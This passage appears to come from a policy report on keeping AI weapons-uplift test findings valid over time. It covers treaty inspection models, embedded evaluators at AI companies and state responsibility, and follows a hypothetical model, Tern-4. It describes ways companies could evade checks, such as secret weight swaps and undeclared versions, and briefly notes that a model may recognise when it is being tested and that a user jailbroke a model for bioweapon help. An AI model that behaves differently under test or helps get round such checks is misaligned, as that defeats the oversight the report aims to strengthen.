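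Governments may prefer other options. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can ask the Executive Council to clarify a doubtful situation. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state can request a special conference of all the parties. The OPCW can also act without a formal accuser. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), its director-general can open an investigation into serious allegations of chemical attacks, and a team can deploy in under 24 hours.

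### Do unused inspections deter?

Defenders of these mechanisms reply that the possibility of inspection may deter a state from cheating, in which case a lack of requests is a sign of success. But there would also be no requests if states cheated and nobody dared to ask.

A state that opened up to avoid a special inspection would be better evidence. Heinonen notes that the IAEA could have invoked one in South Korea and Libya, but both gave inspectors everything they asked for. The threat of a special inspection may have helped, though Libya had already agreed with the United States and Britain to give up its weapons programmes before inspectors went in.

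Syria's case is evidence against the idea that the possibility of a challenge inspection deters violations. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, and in 2020 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that its forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a party of such a violation, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the states that bombed Syria in April 2018, after another reported attack, should have used the treaty instead. However, a government fighting for survival is hard to deter by any means, so Syria's case is weak evidence of how a chemical company or a cautious ministry would behave.

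Inspections also deter better when they are used. By the earlier calculation, deterring a cheater who faces a 22 per cent chance of detection takes a penalty of about 3.5 times the gain. If nobody has asked for an inspection in almost 30 years, a cheater might put the chance at 1 per cent, and the penalty would have to be 99 times the gain. On balance, the claim that challenge inspections deter without being used looks weak. Short-notice access has a better record, because inspectors use it often and no government has to accuse another.

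### Triggers that need no accuser

Governments writing an AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance that certain events trigger a re-test. For Tern-4, these events might be a hash that doesn't match, a jump in the monthly sentinel score, a missed report or a serious incident. Company and EU rules already contain such triggers, but the company usually judges whether one has occurred. An agreement between states would need a neutral inspectorate to make that judgment.

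A re-test is much less insulting when it is triggered automatically, and no government has to reveal a source or risk raising a false alarm. Frequent automatic re-tests also help hide the rare one prompted by a secret tip. An agreement could also let each party choose a few models a year for re-testing without giving reasons.

Automatic output comparison also produces false alarms. Suppose an agreement covers 50 models and companies secretly upgrade two of them in a year. The comparison catches 90 per cent of the upgraded models, but also flags 20 per cent of the others at some point because of harmless changes such as new server software. The inspectorate would get about 11 alarms, of which only one in six would be real. Governments would soon abandon the system if every alarm counted as an accusation. If an alarm led only to a two-day comparison with the stored version, the inspectorate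 could check them all in about a month of work.

Automatic triggers can also discourage honest reporting. A company that knows an incident report will bring inspectors has a reason to call the incident minor. The response to a report should therefore be light at first, and the strongest triggers should rely on data the company doesn't control. Sensors abroad can detect an underground nuclear test whether or not the country reports it. Similarly, inspectors can use a customer account to measure what Tern-4 does today without relying on the company's reports.

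Some discretion over when to inspect has to remain. Inspectors' samples showed that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but another country's satellites revealed the two hidden sites. A version of Tern-4 that its company sells only to a defence ministry would never set off a trigger based on the public product. The test-ban negotiators kept a vote on inspections even though they had a worldwide network of sensors, perhaps partly because a small earthquake or a mine blast can look like a weak nuclear explosion.

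### A suspected upgrade

Suppose Tern-4's home government relies on the June finding as proof of compliance, and in October a foreign government suspects that the company has secretly replaced the model with a stronger one. The foreign government has tested the public product since June on 200 harmless cyber tasks, with the same scaffold and token budget each time. The product's score has risen from 31 to 44 per cent.

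Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. But a government that tests 50 models a month this way makes 600 comparisons a year, so it should expect about four such gaps by chance. It should repeat the test on new tasks before complaining.

If the second test gives the same result, the government can hand over its prompts, the scaffold, dated transcripts and an output comparison that shows when the answers changed. None of this exposes any secrets. It is strong evidence that something changed on the company's side, but not that the weights did. The company might have allowed more computing time per answer or added a tool, though either change could also undermine the finding.

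Transcripts are also easy to forge, so the government should first take its evidence privately to the inspectorate, which could repeat the queries from ordinary customer accounts. AI inspectors can gather some of their best evidence this way before the company knows about the inquiry, whereas nuclear inspectors needed North Korea's permission to take any samples.

A tip from an employee that the company swapped the weights would be more direct evidence, but the foreign government probably couldn't show it to anyone without putting the employee in danger. It could still use the tip to decide what to test. An intercepted message might be just as hard to share.

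Inspectors would need access faster than any existing treaty provides, because the company could quickly restore the March weights. If they only looked at what was running when they arrived, even two hours' notice would be too long, let alone the chemical convention's five days.

| What has to happen | How soon after the request | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| The company saves the weights, filters, settings and logs in use | Within minutes | Chemical convention: the state starts recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival |
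| The company explains the change | 1 day | Additional Protocol: the state gets a chance to clarify |
| Inspectors compare the saved system with the March version | 2 to 5 days | Chemical convention: access within about 5 days of notice |
| Testers run a full re-test | About 20 business days | EU Code's normal minimum for most evaluations |

The company could ignore the order to save everything, restore the March weights and deny that anything had changed, but it would then have to explain the inspectorate's transcripts. Inspectors would run the stored March version on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and the company's declared settings. If it scored about 31 per cent when the public product had scored 44 per cent a week earlier, new server software would be an unconvincing explanation. Like North Korea's nuclear waste, the earlier answers are evidence of past activity, and the company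 can't hide them once somebody else has a copy.

Inspectors might find an innocent cause within a day. For example, the company might show that it had raised the time limit in August, reported this on time and stayed within the budget the testers used in June. The order to save evidence should therefore come before the company's chance to explain, and any public accusation should come after that explanation. Until the re-test is finished, the foreign government could treat the June finding as suspended without claiming that anyone had broken the ban.

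The same procedure would fail if the company served the stronger model to only a few customers. The public scores would stay at 31 per cent, and the company could delete the private copy before inspectors arrived. Inspectors would have to rely on records made before the suspicion arose, such as hardware attestations, which may not cover every machine.

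## Proposals for keeping findings current under an AI agreement

At the start of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with weapons help from AI models, so no inspector has the right to order a re-test of a model like Tern-4. The older chemical and biological weapons conventions ban assistance but have no rules for testing software. Agreements between governments on AI itself are mostly agreements to hold talks.

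In September the United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' texts. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). His wording does not cover models already on sale. The exchange could still help governments interpret each other's findings, because they need to know how much elicitation went into a test to make sense of its result.

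Bessent said that when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement concerns armed forces rather than help to weapon-makers. Trump told Fox News that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (quoted in Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

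The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the signatories as pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its part as accepting independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as described without checking how old its last weapons-uplift test is. The pledge seems to have no re-testing interval.

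In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two institutions for discussion, a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on non-military AI and does not inspect companies. Governments might learn from its reports that elicitation methods have improved, which would be a reason to doubt old findings in general, but somebody else would have to re-test Tern-4.

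### What verification proposals say about time

Researchers have written much more about how states could check compliance with an AI agreement than about how often to check it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a rule that companies may deploy powerful models widely only after a risk evaluation, and describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attacker.

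Records from the chips could show whether the deployed Tern-4 is the one that was tested, much as hardware attestation does. The devices could run all the time, so nobody would have to choose how often to check the model's identity. But the records, like a hash, could not show that a new scaffold had made the June finding out of date.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible. They argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. Relying on inspections would let governments start sooner, but it would leave gaps between visits that a continuous record would close.

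The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a full draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would limit how much computing a training run may use. The parties would check compliance by tracking chips and their use, with challenge inspections for suspected violations. The main limits depend on the size of a run rather than on a test result, so they would not lapse when a test gets old. MIRI acknowledges that they would still weaken over time, because better training methods would let companies build stronger models under the same limit.

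The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements and how rival states could verify them, focusing on whether verification is possible at all. None of the four works focuses mainly on how long a test finding stays valid, so negotiators would have to take the re-testing interval from elsewhere, such as the growth formula, and add their own triggers.

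### Evaluators who stay

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators would be present continuously instead of visiting occasionally. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that embedded evaluators are there by invitation and lack the public authority of bank examiners.

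*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives three reasons for not relying on tests of the finished model. Some dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo is mainly concerned with AI that escapes control, but the second reason applies equally to weapons. An evaluator who sits with the staff could learn that they plan to loosen Tern-4's filter next week, or that one of them has found a much better scaffold.

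Anthropic and OpenAI have put their pledges into practice on different terms. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic, announced on 15 October, with Apollo's at OpenAI, announced on 16 November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
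| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others |
| Publishing | No prior approval; redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The details on METR come from Clubic and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Those on Apollo come mostly from announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's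 internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Neither arrangement provides ongoing monitoring of weapons findings, but Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, so it has at least one partner with the right expertise.

An earlier METR project at Anthropic gives some idea of what deep access can achieve. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published its results on 5 November. An Anthropic co-founder said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed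 the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. That threshold does not concern weapons, but the case shows an outsider with access questioning a company's own judgement.

The review came out 113 days after the date it assessed. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Evaluators who are always present may learn of a problem within days, but a foreign government that waits for the published report still gets outdated findings.

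METR also estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. If growth in weapons-related skills sped up as much, an eight-month validity window would shrink to about four months, and two months of testing plus two of response would use up all of it.

### Capture and limited access

An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may become reluctant to embarrass it. Companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. The pool of evaluators is also small. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to a press report that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI considered buying another of its assessors, Goodfire, for more than 5 billion dollars, and Goodfire refused. To address this dependence, Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should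 not rely on it financially. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Redaction is harder to solve because some of it is reasonable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators kept the right to disclose that removal. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could help others go faster. The conflict would be more serious in a weapons evaluation, since the best evidence that a model is dangerous may be dangerous to share. Without that evidence, a treaty partner would have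 to trust the evaluator, and a Chinese ministry may not trust an American non-profit.

Limits on access matter most when the company has something to hide. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team and choose which staff they talk to. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible for a security flaw, but a government would keep relying on the earlier finding in the meantime.

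Even cooperative companies may give evaluators more material than they can review. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability" than people. Evaluators also become targets for theft. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

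Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. A treaty could fix the last problem with a rule that automatically suspends a no-uplift finding when an evaluator doubts it in writing. The suspension would last until a re-test, whether or not the company agreed.

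### Twelve months with Tern-4

Suppose an agreement combined five kinds of check on Tern-4:

- The company reports any change to the weights, tools, limits or filters five days ahead and lodges a hash of every model file it serves.
- Testers run 200 secret cyber tasks each month, both on the public product and on the stored version with the newest outside tools.
- Inspectors arrive on random dates, twice a year on average, and compare the files in use with the lodged hashes.
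- Embedded evaluators work at the company all year.
- A full test lasting two months renews the finding each June.

The testers sign the first finding on 1 June. Tern-4 solves 30 per cent of the cyber tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt, below the danger level of 50 per cent. Customers get only 2 million tokens. The finding lapses if any public tool or model raises the stored version's score by more than 8 points. The finding also covers biological attack plans, but only for beginners who have taken one university biology course.

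In August the company gives notice that it will train Tern-4 further to improve its Spanish, and that it will raise the customers' limit to 20 million tokens. The new limit needs no test because the June testers used more than 20 million tokens. To check the new weights, testers run 1,040 attempts with each version, and the success rate is 31 per cent with the new version and 30 per cent with the old one. That is enough data to show that any rise is below 5 points, so the finding now covers the August version.

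On 1 September engineers start sending a fifth of requests to a compressed copy of the model to save money, not realising that they have to report it. The copy refuses fewer dangerous questions. On 14 October an inspector on a random visit finds a file with an unknown hash. The chance of at least one such visit in those six weeks was only about one in five. The company withdraws the copy until testers have checked its refusals.

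On 12 December a rival company publishes the weights of a strong model. Two days later, staff at Tern-4's developer discover that Tern-4 and the new model work unusually well together, and discuss this in the company chat. The developer has nothing to report because it has not changed anything. The monthly test on 5 January includes the rival's model, and the pair solves 41 per cent of the tasks. The finding is suspended because this is 11 points above the June score. Governments had relied on it for 24 days after it lapsed. An evaluator with access to the chat might have known about the problem on 14 December.

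A re-test lasting 20 business days confirms the score of 41 per cent. Testers then add the allowance from the earlier example, 11 points for longer runs and 8 for new techniques, and the total of 60 per cent is a clear fail. The company responds in February by cutting the customers' limit to 5 million tokens, at which the pair scores 23 per cent. Since the company controls the limit, the testers now add only the 8 points for new techniques, for a total of 31 per cent. Tern-4 passes again, but only as a hosted product whose customers cannot get round the limit by pooling accounts. If somebody stole the weights, the finding would lapse that day.

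In March police arrest a man who had used a jailbreak to get Tern-4's help with a biological attack plan. The company saves a copy of the system as it was, reports the case within two days, and the home government passes a warning through an incident channel like the American and Chinese one. The jailbreak does not contradict the biological finding, because the testers had used a version without refusals. But the man has a doctorate in microbiology, and the finding covered only beginners. The problem is that nobody had tested Tern-4 with people like him, not that a check had missed a change.

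Testers therefore add a group of trained biologists to the full test, which starts on 1 April. The biologists' plans improve by more than the permitted margin. On 1 June the testers sign a narrower finding than the first:

> The August version of Tern-4, limited to 5 million tokens per attempt, stays below the danger level for cyber tasks, whether used alone or with the strongest open-weight model. It raises beginners' scores on biological attack plans by no more than 10 per cent of the scale. This finding does not cover trained biologists.

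For trained biologists, the company now has to rely on filters and account checks, so the government needs a separate safeguard finding for them.

The table also includes an event from October, when the company trained a stronger version of Tern-4 for a defence ministry and ran it on separate machines.

| Event | Company's notice | Monthly test | Random inspection | Embedded evaluators | Yearly full test |
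|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish training | Caught | Missed: 1 point is too small | Would catch it if unreported | Caught | Ten months late |
| Compressed copy | Missed | Missed: measures skill, not refusals | Caught after six weeks | Could catch it in days | Missed: tests the main version |
| Rival's weights | Not covered | Caught after 24 days | Missed | Could catch it in days | More than five months late |
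| Trained attacker | Caught after the arrest | Missed | Missed | Might see flagged chats sooner | Missed until testers added experts |
| Ministry's version | Missed | Missed | Missed: undeclared machines | Depends on their access | Missed |

Embedded evaluators have the best chance of noticing the ministry's version, because colleagues would notice that chips and staff had been diverted to a training run. But the evaluators' access might not cover it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR excludes customer data, and a company could argue that a model built for one client counts as customer data. A ministry would probably also insist on secrecy. The evaluators would then have to rely on an employee willing to tell them, and under terms like OpenAI's, that employee might not be on the approved list.

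## State responsibility when a cleared model is later found to give uplift

In the hypothetical year with Tern-4, the company's home government relied for months on findings that turned out to be too narrow or out of date. Whether the government broke international law depends on what it had promised, whether the conduct was its own, and when the promise took effect.

### What states have promised

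Under Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party promises not to "assist, encourage, or induce any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire biological weapons (text reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*). This wording doesn't mention individuals or terrorist groups. Parties also promise not to transfer biological agents, weapons or equipment to "any recipient whatsoever", but a chatbot's advice is arguably not an agent, weapon or equipment. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the ban as covering assistance to "anyone", which is broader than the treaty's wording.

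This ban fits a typical no-uplift finding badly, because the finding concerns novices and small teams, while Article III covers only state programmes. Novices come under Article IV, which requires each party to take the necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. That clearly covers a novice at home, but less clearly one abroad who uses Tern-4 over the internet. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 fills some of the gap by forbidding states to support non-state actors who try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and by requiring states to pass laws against helping them.

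The Chemical Weapons Convention has a wider ban, under which each party promises never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids (text from PacLII, an online library of Pacific law). According to the OPCW, parties must also pass laws that forbid individuals and companies to do the same things.

No comparable treaty covers cyberattacks. The nearest general rule comes from a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, about mines in the Corfu Channel. The court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, and it repeated the rule in its 2025 opinion on climate change.

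Neither convention allows a margin for small amounts of help. Tern-4's finding does not rule out that the model improves a beginner's attack plan by up to 10 per cent of the scale. A government could argue that so little help is not "assistance", but the words "in any way" make that argument difficult for chemical weapons. The margin would be much safer legally if the parties to an AI agreement adopted it.

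### Whose act is it?

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers and courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds all states. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributed to it violates one of its international obligations.

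The acts of ministries, courts, police and government laboratories count as the state's own. A private company's acts normally do not, unless the law gives the company governmental powers, the state directs or controls the conduct, or the state later adopts the conduct as its own. So if Tern-4's company sells a dangerous model, the sale is normally not an act of its home state.

The state can still be responsible for failing to regulate the company. In its climate opinion, the ICJ found that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters with enough care. The wrongful act is the state's own failure, so the company's conduct does not have to be attributed to the state. The court added that granting exploration licences or subsidies for fossil fuels may also be part of a wrongful failure to act. A government that licensed or subsidised Tern-4 despite signs of danger would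 be open to a similar argument.

The state's responsibility also depends on who tested the model. If a government institute tested Tern-4 carelessly, its carelessness counts as the state's own conduct. The same is probably true of a private laboratory that the law empowers to clear models on the government's behalf. If the company tested its own model and the government merely passed the result to its treaty partners, a court would look at how well the government checked that result.

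A government that uses a model itself cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to the company's independence. If the defence ministry lends its stronger version of Tern-4 to an ally's secret biological weapons programme, the state has directly assisted another state, and a finding that cleared the public version is no defence.

The assistance bans do not mention knowledge, so lawyers can disagree about whether a government can "assist" by accident. The Commission's general rule on helping another state to break the law requires the helper to know the circumstances. If the bans work the same way, a government that honestly believed Tern-4 was harmless has not broken them. It would be exposed mainly under the duties to legislate and prevent.

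### Results and reasonable measures

A state breaches an obligation of result if it fails to achieve or prevent a specified outcome, however hard it tried. A due diligence obligation requires only reasonable measures to prevent harm, including harm by private actors. For Tern-4, a result rule might be "no model offered from a party's territory shall exceed the margin". A diligence rule might be "each party shall take all reasonable measures to prevent companies from offering such a model".

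Under the result rule, a past finding is only evidence about the model, so it is no defence once a better test shows that Tern-4 exceeds the margin. Under the diligence rule, the finding is also evidence of what the government did and knew, so it can still help the government after it has proved wrong. A careless government may fare better under the result rule. If it never tests anything and its companies' models happen to be harmless, it has not broken that rule, but it may have broken a duty to assess risks.

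A state that promises to "ensure" that no model exceeds the margin is probably promising its best efforts, not a guaranteed result. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, interprets a similar duty. States that sponsor deep-seabed mining companies must "ensure" that the companies obey the rules. The chamber read this as a duty to make the best possible efforts, because it is not reasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction. Negotiators who want states to guarantee that no AI model exceeds the margin would have to write that explicitly.

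New scientific or technological knowledge can also make reasonable measures insufficient without any change in the law, as the chamber noted. It added that riskier activities call for more care, and found that a state would fail in its duty if it ignored plausible signs of danger merely because the science was incomplete. In 2025 the ICJ went further, holding that states must actively seek the information they need to judge a risk and that more is expected of states with more resources. It also recalled its 1997 ruling that states must weigh new standards when they continue old activities as well as when they start new ones.

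These advisory opinions concern the sea and the climate and are not binding, so a court would apply them to weapons only by analogy. If it did, it would base much of the standard on the published science of testing. A government that relied on a test with a tight token limit in 2025 could say it had followed normal practice, but one that did so after AISI's March 2026 findings on token limits would need a better explanation.

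### When a breach begins

Under Article 13 of the Commission's articles, a state can breach an obligation only while the obligation binds it. Article 14 distinguishes a completed act, whose effects may last, from an act that continues. If a company serves Tern-4 from its own computers, the situation continues for as long as the service does. If it publishes the weights, a government could argue that publication was an act completed that day.

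Suppose an AI agreement binds Tern-4's home state from 1 July, and the company published the weights on 15 June. The government could argue that the agreement's ban on publishing dangerous weights does not apply to that earlier release, even though people might use the copies for years. An agreement would have to cover existing copies expressly, perhaps by requiring states to declare them and warn others.

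The leading judgment on duties to prevent is the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually called the Bosnian Genocide case. The court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, but did not hold it responsible for committing the genocide or for complicity in it. The duty to act arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state breaches that duty only if genocide occurs, in line with the Commission's rule that a duty to prevent an event is breached when the event happens.

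This rule would work poorly for AI if the "event" were an attack. A government could knowingly leave a dangerous model on sale for ten years without committing a breach, as long as nobody used it successfully in an attack. An agreement should therefore define the event as the sale of a model that exceeds the margin. It could also make testing and reporting separate duties, so that missing a test is a breach whatever the model can do. The ICJ's environmental cases already treat such procedural duties as separate from the duty to prevent harm.

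The court also held that a state is responsible only if it "manifestly" failed to take measures within its power. Forlati's *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* notes that the court declined to spell out the duty in more detail. If judges applied the same test to weapons uplift, a state might not be responsible for ordinary carelessness. Judges would not have to apply it, because the court cautioned that it was not laying down a general rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent.

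The four cases below start from the same facts. Testers sign Tern-4's finding on 1 June, the company starts selling access on 15 June, and the agreement binds the company's home state from 1 July. The agreement defines the event as the sale of a model above the margin.

### The test was wrong

On 10 September an outside team shows that Tern-4 helps beginners by far more than the margin. The team uses a scaffold that has been public since January, which the testers never tried.

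Under the result rule, the reasoning is short:

1. Tern-4 exceeded the margin from its first day on sale.
2. The agreement did not bind the state until 1 July, so the first two weeks do not count.
3. The rule concerns the outcome, so the government's honest belief in the finding is irrelevant.
4. The breach began on 1 July and lasts until the company fixes or withdraws the model.

Under the diligence rule, there is a breach only if the government also fell short of reasonable care. If its own institute did the test and the scaffold was well known in the field, the government should have learned of the danger before 1 June, and the breach again begins on 1 July. If the scaffold was an obscure file that no competent tester would have found, there is no breach before the outside team reports its result. The duty to act starts with that report, and a government that spends three months disputing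 the result before restricting the model would probably be in breach for most of that time.

### The company changed the model

On 1 August the company secretly replaces the March weights with stronger ones, and an inspector finds out on 14 October. The finding lapses on 1 August, but the lapse is not a breach of a ban on uplift.

If a re-test shows that the model exceeds the margin, the breach dates from 1 August under the result rule. The company's deception does not excuse the state, though the state can punish the company under domestic law.

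Whether the government met the diligence rule depends on how it supervised the company. If it required companies to report changes, checked them at random and punished false reports, it has a good case that it acted reasonably until 14 October. If it relied on the company's word, a court might ask why nobody was comparing the outputs. The hourly checks described earlier are cheap to run, and under the climate opinion, states are expected to use readily available technology to address a risk. A government could also require companies to reveal the probabilities that these checks need. On this argument, a government that did no checking should have noticed the change in early August.

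The government may also have promised to tell its treaty partners about any change within five days. If the deadline runs from the change itself, the government missed it on 6 August without knowing. If it runs from the day the government learned of the change, it had until 19 October. The treaty wording could mean either, so the parties should specify which date starts the deadline.

### Somebody else added a tool

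On 20 August a programmer in another country publishes a scaffold that raises Tern-4's uplift above the margin. The scaffold did not exist in June, so nobody could have tested the model with it then. The company and its home government have taken no new action.

Under the result rule, whether there is a breach depends on what the rule covers. If the ban applies to the tested configuration, there is no breach, because that configuration has not changed. If it applies to what users can get from the model, the breach starts on 20 August, before anybody in the home state could have heard of the scaffold. The government might plead force majeure, the Commission's term for an unforeseen event outside a state's control that makes compliance materially impossible. That would excuse very little for a hosted model, because the company can restrict access within a day. If the company had published the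 weights, compliance might be impossible, but the state may have accepted that risk by letting it publish them, which would make the defence unavailable.

Under the diligence rule, there is no breach on 20 August. If the government tests the model every month with the latest public tools and sees the jump on 5 September, its duty to act starts then, and it stays within the law if the company restricts Tern-4 within days. If the government tests only once a year and finds the jump the following June, a court would ask when it should have known. Other states could argue that its duty still began in early September, because the scaffold was public and monthly tests were affordable. The case against the government would be weaker if the scaffold had circulated only in a private group.

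The programmer's acts do not normally count as acts of either state. If the programmer's own government knew that the tool was dangerous, it might have broken a duty of its own. That would not excuse Tern-4's home state, because the ICJ accepts that injured states can hold each responsible state to account separately.

### Only the baseline moved

On 1 November, regulators in another country take two strong rival models off the market. As in the earlier example, Tern-4's marginal uplift rises from 2 points to 6, above the permitted limit of 5.

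If the agreement uses a moving baseline and a result rule, Tern-4's home state is in breach from 1 November because of the withdrawal, a safety measure taken by another government. Under a diligence rule, the state would have a reasonable time to recalculate and respond, starting from the day the withdrawal became public. With a fixed baseline, the withdrawal changes nothing, so any breach began when the agreement took effect.

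Marginal uplift can also fall after a breach begins. Suppose a strong open-weight model appears on 12 December and brings Tern-4's marginal uplift back to 2 points. The continuing breach ends that day, but the government remains responsible for the breach between 1 November and 12 December.

The parties can also tighten the rule themselves. If they halve the margin from 1 January, Article 13 protects everything the company sold in December but not continued service in January. The parties would need to exempt older models expressly or give them a grace period.

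### What the state owes

A state in breach must end the breach, repair the injury it caused and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not repeat the breach. Due diligence can also require notice and new tests, although the Commission's articles do not list them as separate remedies. The ICJ found that preventing environmental harm can require states to assess risks and to notify and consult others.

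| Case | Stopping | Notice | New tests | Reparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong test | Restrict or withdraw Tern-4 | The error and every finding that used the same method | Tern-4 and the other affected models | For harm traceable to a breach |
| Silent change | Restore the March version or restrict the new one | What changed, when, and who used it | The new version | As above; the state may recover money from the company |
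| Added tool | Restrict access; impossible for published copies | A warning to all parties, since the tool may strengthen other models | Tern-4 and similar models with the tool | For harm after the government should have acted, under a diligence rule |
| Moved baseline | Restrict if the new figure exceeds the margin | The new calculation | Usually a recalculation | Rarely any |

Under the diligence rule, a government may have to notify others and run tests even if it is not in breach. If it learns of a new scaffold on 5 September, it should warn others that week, and the warning is not an admission of breach.

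Compensation will be hard to get. A state can be responsible without causing harm, but to get compensation an injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link, in the ICJ's words, between the breach and its injury. By the earlier calculation, only one in ten successful attackers who used Tern-4 would have failed with the best rival models, and the injured state would have trouble proving that its own attacker was among them. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ issued a formal declaration that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, but awarded no money for that breach because it could not conclude with enough certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried to prevent it.

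The demand to stop is therefore more useful than the claim for money. The Commission's articles also let uninjured states demand an end to a breach of an obligation that protects a common interest, as a ban on weapons assistance surely does. Where they could bring the claim is less clear. A party can complain to the Security Council about a breach of the biological convention, but a permanent member can veto any action. States can take a dispute under the chemical convention to the ICJ only if both sides agree.

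### Should a good finding protect the government?

Under the Commission's articles, good faith alone is not a defence. A state that breaks a rule by honest mistake has still broken it, unless the rule requires knowledge or intent. If the parties to an AI agreement want a valid finding to protect a government from responsibility, they have to write that into the text.

Under Article 55 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the articles give way to special rules that states agree among themselves. The Commission notes that states may limit the consequences of a breach in advance. The wording of such rules has to be clear. In 2025 the ICJ refused to treat the climate treaties as replacing the ordinary rules of responsibility because it found no sign that the parties had meant them to.

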